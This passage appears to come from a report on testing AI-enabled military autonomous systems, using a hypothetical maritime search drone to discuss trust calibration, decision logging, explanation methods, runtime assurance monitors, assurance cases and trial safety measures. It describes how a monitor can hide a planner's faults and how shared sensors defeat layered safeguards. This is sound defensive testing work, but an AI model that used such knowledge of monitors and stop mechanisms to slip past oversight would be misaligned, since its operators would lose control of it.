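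This is a better starting point than whether people are confident, because each part concerns what they can do with the system. Testers could ask whether the pilot noticed the contact, made the right decision with the information on the display, and reached the boat. By that standard, crew A's acceptance of 24 false reports is a problem, however confident its pilots feel. CDAO was less careful when it announced the frameworks, describing them as aimed at building trust in AI-enabled systems. That is the right aim only when people trust a system too little.

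The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives more detailed advice. It distinguishes trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. For human-autonomy teaming, it calls for testers to go beyond questionnaires about users' opinions and understand how the team works, who depends on whom, and how mistakes spread from one member to another.

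The guidebook is frank about the state of the methods. Its executive summary describes the department's models and measures for teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The chapter on teaming gives several reasons:

- Current test cases often don't treat people and machines as partners.
- Reaction time and accuracy may miss important parts of human performance in a complicated operation.
- Test interfaces often don't show the system's status and priorities clearly enough.
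- Programmes have limited resources for measuring human performance.

The chapter on methods is more optimistic. It recommends established, standardised measures of situation awareness and role clarity, meaning whether everyone knows who is responsible for what, but says that validating them will take significant investment. The advice is practical for situation awareness, because probes for it have a long history in aviation. For role clarity, a programme will probably have to write its own questions and test them before the operational trial.

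The guidebook also adapts the tests to how closely a person is involved, which it divides into three categories. The search aircraft falls into each of them at different times.

| The person's role | When this applies to the search aircraft | Main focus of testing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: approves or rejects recommendations | The pilot judges a reported contact | Whether the display supports an informed decision |
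| On the loop: monitors and steps in when necessary | The aircraft chooses where to search | Whether the system detects and flags problems, and the pilot responds effectively |
| Out of the loop: no oversight or intervention | The radio link fails | Whether the aircraft works reliably within its instructions |

Testers must also cover changes from one role to another. When the link returns after ten minutes, the pilot must work out what the aircraft searched, which contacts it stored and whether it is already flying home. High scores in each role separately would not show that this handover works. The guidebook describes a case in which experts analysed an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after it had gone through the required safety processes but before it flew. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the autonomy, and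 the team made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Finding some teamwork failures therefore takes less effort by analysis than by watching pilots.

Work on better measures continues. Mezzacappa (2025) describes the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the department uses to help ensure that AI systems are trustworthy before they reach troops. A Human Factors and Ergonomics Society working group is developing a standard for testing human-AI systems, but it has concentrated so far on an outline, according to the society's *Proposed Standard*. For now, each programme has to justify its own choice of measures.

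### Comparing crews with and without the aircraft

The purchase decision depends on whether a squadron finds more boats with the search aircraft than without it, so the trial needs some crews to search without it for comparison. Those crews should have whatever the squadron would otherwise use, such as an extra observer, and search under the same conditions. It would be unfair to compare a pilot helped by the aircraft with one who has the same radio duties and no help.

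Ideally, each crew should search once with the aircraft and once without it, and half the crews should start with it. Otherwise, crews might do better in the second search because they have had more practice. The boats need to move between searches, or the pilots will remember where they were.

A simpler comparison needs no extra testing. If a crew had accepted all 200 reports in the earlier example, it would have made 160 correct decisions, or 80%. Both real crews scored 83%, so each crew's judgement added only six correct decisions. The programme might ask whether that gain is worth the pilot's attention. In haze, with half the reports right, accepting everything would score 50%, and the same judgement would add many more correct decisions.

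### Training and familiarity

Operational testers need typical users who have taken the standard course. A second group without the course can help explain the trained users' results, but its scores shouldn't count toward the finding on effectiveness. If trained and untrained pilots both accept 60% of false reports, the course isn't helping them spot errors, and the display may need work. If trained pilots accept only 10%, the squadron needs to know how much pilots' performance depends on the course and how long the effect lasts.

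Porter and Fealing's random assignment of explanations is a useful model for this comparison, but 63% of the 120 people who left their experiment early were in the group that received the explanation. If the least patient people leave one group more often, the groups are no longer alike, and a difference in their scores may not come from the training. Testers should report who drops out as well as who finishes.

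People also need time to settle on how much to rely on a machine. In the same experiment, participants' reliance became steady after about 15 decisions on average, and 12% never reached a steady level. Sorting pictures is much simpler than searching the sea, so pilots may take longer. If a pilot gets ten reports on each flight, a trial with one flight per pilot would mostly measure first impressions. Testers should analyse the early flights separately rather than discard them, because a squadron's first week with the aircraft is also real use.

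### Planting machine errors

A dependable aircraft makes too few mistakes to show how pilots handle them. If 95% of its reports are right, 200 reports will contain about ten errors. A pilot who accepts three of the ten has an acceptance rate of 30%, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 61%. With 40 errors, of which the pilot accepts 12, the interval narrows to between 18% and 44%.

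Testers can therefore plant errors, either by putting decoys in the water or by inserting false reports into the data link. The best errors to plant are false reports that the aircraft itself made during developmental flights. An absurd error, such as a report of a boat on a hillside, is so easy to catch that it would make pilots look better than they are. Testers should plant some errors after a long run of correct reports, when the pilot is most likely to have stopped checking. Someone responsible for flight safety must know about every planted error and be able to stop the trial.

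Adding too many errors changes the behaviour that testers want to measure. If testers raise the number of errors in 200 reports from 10 to 40, an aircraft that is normally right 95% of the time is right only 80% of the time, and sensible pilots will trust it less. Testers can also use this effect to measure trust, by flying some sessions with few errors and others with many. Pilots whose trust is calibrated should be more cautious in the sessions with many errors, especially if the display shows that visibility has worsened. The testers can then calculate the team's expected score for the mix of conditions the squadron will meet.

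### Having enough crews

If crew A used an old display and crew B a new one, the difference in their results might come from the displays or from the people. Testers can separate these effects by having each crew use both displays in a balanced order. If crew A still accepts about 60% of false reports with the new display, the old display was probably not the main cause. Two crews would still be too few to predict how other squadrons will behave.

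More reports from the same crews don't solve this, because each crew has its own habits. The approximation that reduces the value of flights on the same day works for crews too. If the correlation between decisions by the same crew is 0.2, the numbers look like this:

| Design | Wrong reports in total | Equivalent independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 6 crews, 40 wrong reports each | 240 | 27 |
| 6 crews, 80 wrong reports each | 480 | 29 |
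| 12 crews, 40 wrong reports each | 480 | 55 |

Doubling the number of crews doubles the evidence, whereas collecting twice as many reports from each crew adds almost nothing. The draft strategy for the search aircraft provides only six squadron pilots. If the squadron can't spare more pilots for flights, the programme can test others in a simulator. Some of the six would also need to use the simulator, so that testers can check whether pilots accept the same kinds of reports there as in the air.

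## Collecting evidence of how the system decided

A trial with enough crews can show how often a squadron will find boats with the search aircraft. It may not show why the aircraft missed some boats, and the reason matters when the squadron moves to a different coast. Testers therefore need *outcome evidence*, which is data on what happened, such as boats found or reports accepted. They also need *decision evidence*, which is data on how the system came to act, such as what it sensed, what it inferred and which options it chose among.

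### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a developer offers two versions of the aircraft for finding vehicles on land. The test range has 40 vehicles, 36 on roads and 4 off them, and each version finds 36. System A misses four at random, while System B misses the four that are off the roads.

Both score 90%. If the squadron moves to an area where half the vehicles are off-road, system A will still find about 90% of them, but system B will find only 50%.

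More detailed outcome data would show the difference. If testers recorded where each vehicle stood, they would see that system B found 36 of 36 on roads and 0 of 4 off them. If the four misses were random, the chance of their being exactly the four off-road vehicles would be 1 in 91,390. Four vehicles are too few for a precise estimate, but the testers could say with 90% confidence, without knowing anything about the software, that system B finds fewer than 44% of off-road vehicles.

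This works only if someone recorded the right condition. Testers who search through many conditions afterwards will also find patterns that mean nothing. Suppose they recorded 20 unrelated yes-or-no conditions, each true of half the vehicles and none with any effect on the result. The chance that all four misses share the same answer for any one condition is about 11%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 seems to explain every miss is about 89%. Testers can find out whether a condition affects the result by running more trials, for example by driving the same vehicle on and off the road.

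Even then, the testers would know where system B fails but not why. Several faults could produce the same 0 of 4.

| Possible cause | What recordings from the aircraft would show | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| The route planner follows roads | The camera never pointed at the fields | Change the search pattern |
| The classifier treats a road as a sign of a vehicle | Clear images of vehicles in fields, with low scores | Retrain on images of off-road vehicles |
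| A filter discards contacts far from mapped roads | High scores, then a deletion | Change the filter |
| Long grass hides the vehicles | Images in which people can't see the vehicles either | Fit a different sensor |

Each cause would also lead to different mistakes elsewhere. If the classifier relies on the road, it may miss vehicles on a road covered in snow, which a summer trial would not reveal. If the filter is the cause, an outdated map will affect the results but snow will not.

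The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a car that stops whenever its vision software detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The car would pass every test in which the only red object was a stop sign. The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems explains more generally that a model can receive far more inputs than testers can try, so it can do well on the test cases by luck. The department wants assurance that the model decides "for the right reasons".

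### What the AI test manual demands and what it permits

The guidebooks offer advice, so the AI test manual determines how much of this evidence a programme has to collect. Many of the manual's paragraphs concern outcome evidence or decision evidence, though it doesn't use those terms. In the ordinary reading, a paragraph that says "must" or "will" imposes a duty, one that says "should" makes a recommendation, and one that says "may" gives permission.

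| Subject | Paragraph | Verb | What the programme or its testers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing, processing and acting | 4.3.b(4) | Must | Collect data on how well the system can do each |
| Performance across the operating space | 4.3.b(3) | Must | Define the space, gather evidence and develop a rationale for performance throughout it |
| Emergent behaviour | 3.2.b(3)(f), 3.7.b(6) | Must | Characterise it as a system learns, and document it |
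| Unexpected outcomes | 4.3.b(2) | Must | Document those that occur in the operational environment |
| Access to data and models | 3.7.a(2), 3.8.a | Must | Give testers the training data, model specifications and trained models |
| Ethical principles | 4.1.a(8), 3.3.a(1) | Must, will | Show in the test strategy how the system follows them, and evaluate them |
| Interpretability | 3.3.a(2) | Will | Evaluate how far people can interpret the model's decisions |
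| Users' understanding | 3.3.a(3)(d)–(e) | Will | Evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and interpret its decisions |
| Access through contracts | 4.1.c(1) | Will | Help to shape contract terms on access to model designs and learned parameters |
| Datasets | 3.2.b(1)(a) | Should | Use data that represents real operations |
| The model on its own | 3.2.b(2) | May | Test the model and its learning process apart from the rest of the system |

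Paragraph 4.3.b(4) comes closest to directly requiring evidence of how the system decided. In it, the Department of Defense requires data on the system's capability to perceive its environment, "process associated logic" and carry out tasks. A test agency could meet this requirement narrowly by testing the camera, the classifier and the whole aircraft on separate days and reporting three scores. Under a stricter reading, the agency would follow the same boat through all three stages to identify the stage at which the aircraft lost it. The wording allows either reading, and the test strategy should specify the stricter one.

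The rationale in paragraph 4.3.b(3) has to explain why testers expect the system to perform in conditions they didn't try. No physical law predicts how a learned classifier will behave in those conditions, so testers have to either sample the conditions very densely or find out what the classifier responds to. Few programmes can afford the dense sampling. Paragraph 4.3.b(3) doesn't mention evidence of how the system decided, but most test agencies will struggle to write a convincing rationale without it.

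Testers have a duty to assess interpretability, but there is no minimum standard a system must meet. A test agency could find that nobody can interpret the model's decisions, record this and still judge the system effective. The manual's definition also doesn't specify who should interpret the decisions, an engineer after the flight or a pilot during it, so the strategy should identify these people and state how much time they have. Testers could show analysts some of the model's past decisions, change one feature of a scene and ask them to predict the model's new decision. If the analysts do no better with the model's explanations than without them, the explanations aren't helping.

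The rule on characterising emergent behaviour concerns a system that "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its inputs, so a developer might argue that it doesn't apply to a model that stays fixed after delivery. The duty to document emergent behaviour, in paragraph 3.7.b(6), isn't limited to systems that learn, so the working group must at least record such behaviour for any system under test.

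Testers who have access to a model are not required to examine it. Examining the model on its own is something they "may" do, so a test agency that receives the search aircraft's trained classifier and never opens the file has still complied. None of these paragraphs requires a recorder for the system's internal state, a method for explaining its answers or a structured argument about its safety.

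The Department of Defense office that oversees developmental testing doesn't fill this gap. According to its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, formally approved policy is not yet available, and testers should use the guidebooks in the meantime. For weapons, the HALO Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 4697*, 2026) would require records of decision logic if Congress passed it.

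### The five ethical principles as test criteria

The department adopted its AI ethical principles in February 2020. Some of the tests that a strategy derives from these principles need evidence of how the system decided, as well as evidence of the outcomes.

| Principle | Definition, in short | A possible test on the search aircraft | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Systems and staff use appropriate judgement and care | Assign a mission outside the tested conditions and see whether the unit questions it before launch | Staff decisions |
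| Equitable | The system is fair and unbiased | Compare errors across types of boat, then change a boat's colour in an image and see whether its score changes | Outcomes and model decisions |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods and data | Ask an engineer from outside the project to trace a false report to a model version and its training data | Development records and decision logs |
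| Reliable | The system has defined uses, gives consistent and accurate outputs, and recovers from errors | Repeat missions within those uses, interrupt the power and time the recovery | Outcomes |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | Feed it a false position near a forbidden area and see whether it notices the conflict with its other sensors | Outcomes and system decisions |

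The manual's definition of "traceable" is mostly about whether people understand how developers built the system and how to operate it. A programme with excellent model cards and data cards could claim to meet it without recording any decisions in flight. The department's AI-enabled systems guidebook describes traceability more ambitiously, as the ability to reconstruct how an algorithm came to behave as it does. It recommends that the test strategy also cover recording equipment in the model and planned methods of explanation.

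The cards would help testers explain only some faults. If system B's data card showed that every training image came from a road, testers would have a good idea why it missed vehicles in fields. If the cause were instead a map-based filter that an engineer added later, it might not appear on either card, and testers would need a record of the deleted contacts to find it.

The stop command in the draft strategy covers only half of "governable", because it doesn't test whether the aircraft can detect a problem for itself. If the aircraft turns back just before entering a forbidden area, it may have recognised the boundary, or it may have happened to run low on fuel. The flight path would look the same in both cases, so testers would need a record of why the aircraft turned.

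Reliability is mostly about outcomes, but its usual measure, the average time between failures, doesn't suit autonomous systems well. Software doesn't wear out, and the timing and size of a learned model's errors are hard to predict. The department therefore expects programmes to keep the full history of a system's performance.

The Department of Defense acknowledges in its autonomous systems guidebook that the five principles have no clear, established standards for testing autonomous systems. The guidebook describes a system that commanders want for an imminent operation, where it could save lives. Testers haven't covered some of the expected conditions, and the system has already shown unintended behaviour. Testers can tell the commander how often the system misbehaves and whether anyone can stop it in time, but the commander still has to choose between that risk and the risk to troops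 who fight without the system.

Help with the principles may also be harder to get than it was in 2024, when the department made its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office responsible for the guidance and a toolkit. In its January AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) refocused that office on accelerating seven projects, including one to discover, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI. The memorandum doesn't cancel the principles or the manual's requirement to evaluate them, but a programme that expects advice on them should confirm early who will provide it.

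### Recording each stage of a decision

The methods in the autonomous systems guidebook follow the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model from military decision-making. The search aircraft *observes* when its camera turns light into images. It *orients* when it classifies a shape and places it on a map with other contacts. It *decides* when its software chooses between circling back and continuing, and it *acts* when it turns or sends a report.

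The Department of Defense wants testers to evaluate every stage, because a small fault in one can grow in the next. If the camera's clock is two seconds slow and the aircraft flies at 60 metres per second, the map will place each boat 120 metres from its true position. The software may then treat two sightings of one boat as two boats and use fuel investigating the second. This could happen even if the camera, the classifier and the planner each passed their own test.

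*Cognitive instrumentation* means recording equipment and software that capture what an autonomous system perceived, inferred and chose. The department describes it as a way for testers to tell whether a problem came from a coding error, a weak algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. It involves building the recorder into the system, capturing data from the system's sensors and software, displaying that data in a usable form, and changing the test conditions to see how the system's internal state responds.

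With such a recorder, testers can sort failures by the first stage that went wrong. Suppose the search aircraft misses 20 boats during a trial. The log might show that 8 never entered the camera's view, 7 appeared in clear images but scored below the threshold for a report, 3 scored well but the software merged them with nearby contacts, and 2 led to reports that the radio failed to send. Managers who knew only the total might spend the programme's whole budget on retraining the classifier, which would address at most 7 of the 20 misses.

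The log has to include the options the system rejected as well as the one it chose. Recording only that an aircraft turned north gives testers little more than the outcome. If the log also includes the system's scores of 0.71 for north and 0.70 for east, testers can see that the choice was nearly a tie and that a slight change in the wind might have sent the aircraft east.

### Explaining a learned model's answer

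A log can show that a classifier gave an image a low score, but it often can't show why, because the model's millions of internal numbers have no plain meaning. The Department of Defense's AI-enabled systems guidebook describes several methods that estimate which parts of an input most influenced an answer.

One of them, known as LIME, works by approximation. Testers make many altered copies of an image, for example by covering patches of it, and record the model's score for each copy. They then fit a simple linear equation to the results. For a vehicle that system B found on a road, the equation might be:

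score ≈ 0.25 + 0.60*r* + 0.05*v*

Here *r* is 1 if the road is visible and 0 if the testers have covered it, and *v* is defined the same way for the vehicle. With both visible, the score is 0.90. Covering the vehicle lowers it only to 0.85, but covering the road lowers it to 0.30. The testers would have good reason to suspect that the classifier was mainly detecting roads.

Other methods measure the influence of inputs differently. A *saliency map* shows where a tiny change in the input would change the score most. The *drop column* method removes one input, retrains the model and measures how much its answers change. *Shapley values* average the effect of adding an input across every possible combination of the others. The form the department describes retrains the model for each combination, so ten inputs would require 1,024 versions. This is thorough, but takes too much computation for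 most image classifiers without some shortcut.

Testers can also use *metamorphic testing*, which doesn't require them to know the correct output for each input. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none, and check whether the result matches. If they flip an image of a vehicle horizontally, the system should still recognize the vehicle. If they paste the same vehicle onto a field, system B's score should barely change. A sharp drop would reveal the fault without anyone looking inside the model.

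### Runtime assurance

Testers can also limit how much they need to know about a complicated system by having a simpler one enforce its limits. *Runtime assurance* uses a monitor that checks the system during operation and takes over when the system crosses a boundary. For example, the search aircraft's monitor might compare the aircraft's altitude with its reserved band. If the route planner heads for the crewed aircraft's band, the monitor would override the planner and fly the search aircraft back by fixed rules.

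A monitor can also control whether the system uses a learned model's answer. The Department of Defense describes a design in which the learned model runs beside a less capable but more dependable alternative, and the monitor switches between them. The monitor may check whether the current situation was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the answer. In thick haze, it might switch the search aircraft from its learned search pattern to a plain grid and mark the area as poorly searched.

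The monitor adds work for testers, who now have to check that it detects trouble, that it switches over and back in time, that the alternative does the job adequately and that the parts don't interact badly. For example, a planner and a monitor with slightly different height limits could pass control back and forth every few seconds. Some limits are also hard to define. A height band needs only a number at each edge, but the point at which images become too poor to trust depends on haze, light, distance and the sea.

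Runtime assurance can make outcome evidence more misleading. If the monitor corrects the planner on every flight, testers will record no dangerous approaches, and the planner will look safe. Testers should log each takeover and what the planner was commanding at the time. Runtime assurance also lets them try riskier situations, because the monitor protects the aircraft while they look for the planner's faults.

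### Building up evidence from parts to mission

The Department of Defense says that no single test provides enough evidence about an autonomous system. Tests that cover huge numbers of cases rely on simplifying assumptions, while realistic trials are too slow and expensive to cover many. The department recommends starting with one component, such as the classifier and its camera, and running many cheap tests. The results show where the component clearly works, where it clearly fails and where its performance is uncertain. Testers then use expensive flights to test the uncertain conditions, and add components and harder missions in later rounds.

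If the results of a realistic test contradict those of cheaper tests, an assumption in the cheaper tests is usually wrong. Testers need to find and correct it, then rerun those tests. Suppose an aircraft's camera covers 95% of boats, its classifier recognises 95% of those and its radio delivers 98% of the reports. If the stages are independent, the aircraft should report about 88% of boats. If it reports only 70% in flight tests, the stages are affecting one another, or the separate tests were too easy. Logging each stage would help testers identify which explanation is right.

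Evidence about parts can also support claims that flights alone can't reach, such as fewer than one dangerous approach to the crewed aircraft in 1,000 flights, which would take 2,302 incident-free flights to show with 90% confidence. With a monitor, testers can split the claim in two:

- The planner leaves its height band on at most 2% of flights, which 149 flights without a departure would show with 95% confidence.
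- The monitor stops at least 95% of departures, which 59 successful takeovers in a row would show with 95% confidence.

If both are true, a dangerous approach happens on at most one in 1,000 flights (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). The two halves have a combined chance of error of no more than 10%, so the confidence in the whole claim is at least 90%. The testers have used 208 trials instead of 2,302, and they can provoke the 59 departures far from any crewed aircraft.

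The saving assumes that the departures testers provoke resemble those the planner would cause by itself, and that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the planner fails. If the planner and monitor read the same faulty height sensor, they will fail together, and the true risk could be close to 2%. Decision evidence helps here because testers would see from the logs and design documents that both depend on one sensor.

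### Assurance cases

A programme can use an *assurance case* to combine evidence from flights, simulations, logs and explanations. An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about a system, such as that it is safe or fit for a particular use. Its builders state the main claim, break it down until each sub-claim is specific enough to test, and explain how the evidence supports the sub-claims. They also list *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate.

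Take the claim that pilots can rely on the search aircraft's high-confidence reports in haze. Part of the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of these reports are real boats | Scores on independent images, and flights in haze | All the flights had light haze |
| The classifier responds to the boat rather than the water around it | Images with the boat or the background covered | The altered images look unlike anything the camera would produce |
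| The aircraft lowers its confidence when images are poor | Logs of image quality and confidence | The compressed model on the aircraft behaves differently from the one that testers examined |
| Pilots take the confidence level into account | Recorded acceptances and rejections | The trial's pilots had more practice than the squadron |

Each defeater suggests more work. For example, if all the flights had light haze, the programme can fly in thicker haze or narrow the claim to light haze. Narrowing the claim costs less and may be acceptable if the squadron rarely flies in thick haze.

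The AI test manual requires a rationale for performance across the operating space. It doesn't require an assurance case, but one would be a natural form for that rationale, and the test agency could then include the argument in its final report. The Department of Defense's autonomous systems guidebook lists existing tools, including NASA's AdvoCATE software for managing assurance cases and a process called AMLAS for systems with machine-learning parts.

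The department also warns that large cases take a lot of time to maintain and that overall confidence is difficult to calculate. If the four sub-claims above were independent and each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four held would be about 66%. The format is also biased, because its builders begin with a claim they hope to support. A programme can reduce this bias by having the developer write the argument and the operational test agency write the defeaters.

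### Objections to collecting decision evidence

Some of this evidence may be wrong. A method such as LIME approximates a complicated model with a simpler one, which can misdescribe the original. Suppose a classifier scores an image at 0.9 when both the road and the vehicle are visible, and at 0.1 otherwise. A linear equation fitted equally to the four possible images gives 0.7 when both are visible, 0.3 when only one is and −0.1 when neither is. The equation wrongly implies that a vehicle alone raises the score, and it predicts a score below zero.

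Testers should therefore follow up an explanation with an experiment. If the explanation suggests that the classifier depends on roads, they can move vehicles off the road and count how many the classifier finds. The objection applies much less to logs of the camera's direction, the chosen route or a deleted contact, which record what the system actually did. The Department of Defense accepts that cognitive instrumentation may not make AI components understandable, and that resources for it are lacking.

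Recording also uses storage, power and radio bandwidth. If the search aircraft's camera takes 20 images a second at 2 megabytes each, a three-hour flight produces 432 gigabytes, far too much for most radio links to send during a search. A log of positions, scores and choices at 1 kilobyte per image would take only 216 megabytes. The aircraft could store that log in full, along with the images behind each report and each score just below the threshold. It should also keep a random sample of the other images, because otherwise no image would remain of a boat that the classifier scored close to zero.

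The Department of Defense compares this kind of monitoring with an airliner's flight recorder, for which designers set aside weight and power because investigators need the data. The department suggests that programmes may want to keep the equipment after fielding, despite the cost, because retraining can change a model's performance unpredictably. If the recorder slows the onboard computer, removing it before fielding will make the squadron's aircraft behave differently from the one that testers flew. Testers should run some flights with recording switched off to check for this.

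Vendors have commercial reasons to keep their models private, and may also regard synthetic training data as valuable property. The contract is the best place to settle access, but some methods work without it. LIME and metamorphic testing need only the model's inputs and outputs. A programme can also record the data passed between components. Those records would show that the classifier found a boat and the planner ignored it, without revealing how either works. Repairing the model would still require deeper access.

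Evidence of how a system decided can't make up for poor results. A transparent classifier that misses half the boats is still a bad classifier, and commanders may object that a good explanation of a failure doesn't help a crew in the water. But commanders also have to decide where to send the aircraft next, and past results are a useful guide only if the next place resembles the last one.

Repairs also take longer when testers record only results. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes an analysis by Cummings of two failures involving Cruise self-driving cars, in which one car dragged a pedestrian and another hit an articulated bus. Cummings traced the failures to weaknesses in oversight, design, maintenance and testing, including road maps that nobody had updated with the correct number of lanes. Testers who only counted collisions could not have told whether the cause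 was an outdated map or a limitation of the vision software, and the two need different repairs.

The amount of testing should still suit the system. For a cheap drone that either delivers a package or visibly fails to, a few hundred deliveries in the conditions a unit expects may be enough. The search aircraft needs more, because the pilot gets no sign when it misses a boat and the squadron will take it to coasts where nobody has tested it. Its testers could begin with the small log, the sampled images and a record of every monitor takeover, and pay for deeper analysis only when these reveal a failure they can't explain.

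## Running the trial and recording unexpected behaviour

The search aircraft now has a test strategy, a recorder and six squadron pilots. Before the pilots fly with it, the testers have to make sure the trial can produce usable data and is unlikely to hurt anyone. The safety measures affect what the testers can learn, because an aircraft confined to a box of airspace, with someone ready to take over, may behave differently from one on a real patrol, and so may the people working with it.

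### Readiness and safety release

At the search aircraft's readiness review, the test agency and the programme would confirm that the aircraft carries the software version named in the plan, that the recorders work and that the pilots have finished the standard course. The Department of Defense's AI test manual has test organisations use the mission-based risk assessment to decide when to hold a review, and repeat it after other "significant program perturbations". Retraining a classifier should count as such a perturbation.

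Testers can lose data when equipment or simulations aren't ready, as an Army trial showed. From July to November 2024, soldiers tested a new air defence launcher in an operational demonstration. According to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, the testers wanted a large set of simulated engagements, but nobody had accredited the missile simulation for that use, and it failed to produce a missile flight for most of them. DOT&E had to base its effectiveness findings on two live missile tests. The reload vehicles also broke down, so the unit completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads. A stricter review beforehand might have delayed the trial, but the Army would probably have learned more from it.

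A *safety release* is the Army's formal permission for soldiers to use a system in a trial. It describes the known hazards and sets limits on use. Navy aircraft need a flight clearance, which serves a similar purpose. For the search aircraft, the permission might rule out flights in strong winds or within 500 metres of the crewed aircraft.

Safety engineers normally work from a list of ways a system can fail. They can't write a complete list for learned software, so they have to rely more on protections that work whatever the software does, such as a height band, a range boundary and a stop command.

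### Range limits and the stop command

A range boundary needs a margin inside it, because an aircraft can't turn instantly. Suppose the search aircraft flies straight at the edge of the range at 60 metres per second. If the safety operator takes five seconds to notice and the command takes two seconds to arrive, the aircraft covers 420 metres before it starts to turn. With its wings banked at 30 degrees, its turning radius is:

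*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan 30°) = 3,600 / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 636 metres

It therefore needs about 1,060 metres in total before it is flying parallel to the edge. To allow for wind and position errors, the range might set a margin of 1.5 kilometres.

On a range 10 kilometres square, that leaves 49 of the 100 square kilometres for the search, and the aircraft can cross the usable area in under two minutes. If its route planner goes wrong only after 20 minutes of straight flight, the fault will never appear. To find it, testers need a larger range or a simulation that makes the aircraft's software behave as if the straight flight were longer.

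The stop command should have several levels. The operator might first tell the aircraft to stop searching and start circling, then to fly home, and shut down the engine only as a last resort. Before the squadron pilots take part, testers should try each level, including when the aircraft is handling several contacts. The Department of Defense also wants test agencies to support safeguards for use after fielding, such as automatic disengagement and a return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. The trial is a good opportunity to check that these safeguards work.

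In a jamming trial, testers want to cut the aircraft's radio link to see what it does alone, but the safety operator must still be able to stop it. A separate, protected safety radio allows both, as long as the aircraft's planner and the squadron pilot receive nothing through it. Otherwise the aircraft still has a working link, and testers won't learn what it does alone.

### What safety measures hide

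A safety pilot sits in an aircraft, or at a console on the ground, and takes over if the software does something dangerous. This lets testers fly immature software near other aircraft. But each takeover prevents them from seeing what would have happened next.

Suppose the search aircraft passes the crewed one 40 times. The safety pilot takes over on six passes, and the other 34 end safely. If the safety pilot was too cautious all six times, the aircraft would have caused no dangerous approaches without the takeovers. If every takeover was necessary, it would have caused six, or 15% of the passes. The testers should report that range, and can then narrow it by loading the aircraft's recorded state at each takeover into a simulator and letting the software continue. They should treat takeovers by a runtime assurance monitor the same way.

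Safety measures can also change how people behave. A squadron pilot who knows that a safety pilot is watching the search aircraft may pay it less attention. If the safety pilot always steps in after 10 seconds, the testers won't learn whether the squadron pilot would have noticed the problem after 15. The safety pilot should stay silent and let harmless errors continue, such as searching the wrong bay. Testers should use a simulator to study dangerous errors.

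Sometimes a hazard rules out a test. The Army has no plan to test one version of its extended-range guided rocket in delay mode before fielding it, and DOT&E mentions the danger that unexploded ordnance poses to range staff. DOT&E still recommends that the Army consider the test, because otherwise units could be the first to find out whether that mode works.

In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged whether testing was adequate for 26 systems. It found testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The limitations it lists include safety restrictions and unrealistic range conditions, but it doesn't say how many systems each affected.

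### Flying the trial and keeping the log

On the day of the trial, the testers place the boats and decoys, and the pilots receive the same briefing they would get before a real search. The developer's engineers should stay out of the briefing room and off the radio, because a squadron won't have their help. A test director decides when to pause the trial, and the recorders run from before take-off until after landing.

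The manual requires both the test agency and the working group to document surprises, and the working group must also record problems so that later tests can account for them. The manual doesn't set a format for these records, so the test plan should set one.

Before each flight, the testers and the developer should separately write down what they expect the aircraft to do, so that they can identify unexpected behaviour. Otherwise, if the aircraft spends nine minutes circling an empty patch of sea, the developer can say afterwards that this was normal. The log should also include results that are surprisingly good. If the aircraft finds every boat in thick fog, it may have learned to recognise something peculiar to the test boats.

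An entry for the circling aircraft might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | 10:42, light haze, choppy sea, classifier version 3.1 |
| Expected | The aircraft finishes the northern strip and turns east |
| Observed | It circles one patch of water for nine minutes |
| What the pilot did | Noticed after four minutes and sent two commands, of which the second worked |
| Effect on the mission | The aircraft left the eastern strip, with two boats in it, unsearched |
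| Safety action | None |
| Recorded data | The software treated one buoy as a new contact on each pass |
| Follow-up | Move the buoy, repeat the flight and look for the same pattern in earlier flights |

The entry separates what people saw from the likely cause, which may turn out to be wrong. It also records that the pilot took four minutes, when the draft requirement gave pilots 60 seconds to correct a search of the wrong area. A log of the aircraft alone would leave out this part of the problem.

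Observers miss unexpected events, and comparing two independent logs gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose one observer records 12 events and another records 10, with six in common. The second observer caught half of the first one's events, so the second observer's 10 are probably about half of all the events, which suggests a total of 20. The two observers found 16 between them, so both probably missed about four. The estimate will be too low if both observers tend to notice the same obvious events.

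The Department of Defense requires the test plan to state when, how and how often anyone trains the models, including during test events. If a fault is dangerous, the testers should stop and let the developer repair it. Otherwise, it is usually better to finish the trial with the same version, even though the developer will want to fix the fault as soon as it appears in the log, because a repair restarts the count of flights.

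### The X-62A

Air Combat Evolution, a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), produced the dogfighting program that beat a human pilot in a 2020 simulation. The project then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The Air Force Test Pilot School flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023 under the control of software trained in simulation.

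In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers moved from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to head-on passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off its software, but DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights.

These flights were a research demonstration. They showed that learned software could fly a fighter close to another aircraft within the rules the testers had set. They couldn't show how it would perform in a squadron, because expert test pilots flew a one-off jet and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. The software was also trained with reinforcement learning, which the AI test manual excludes.

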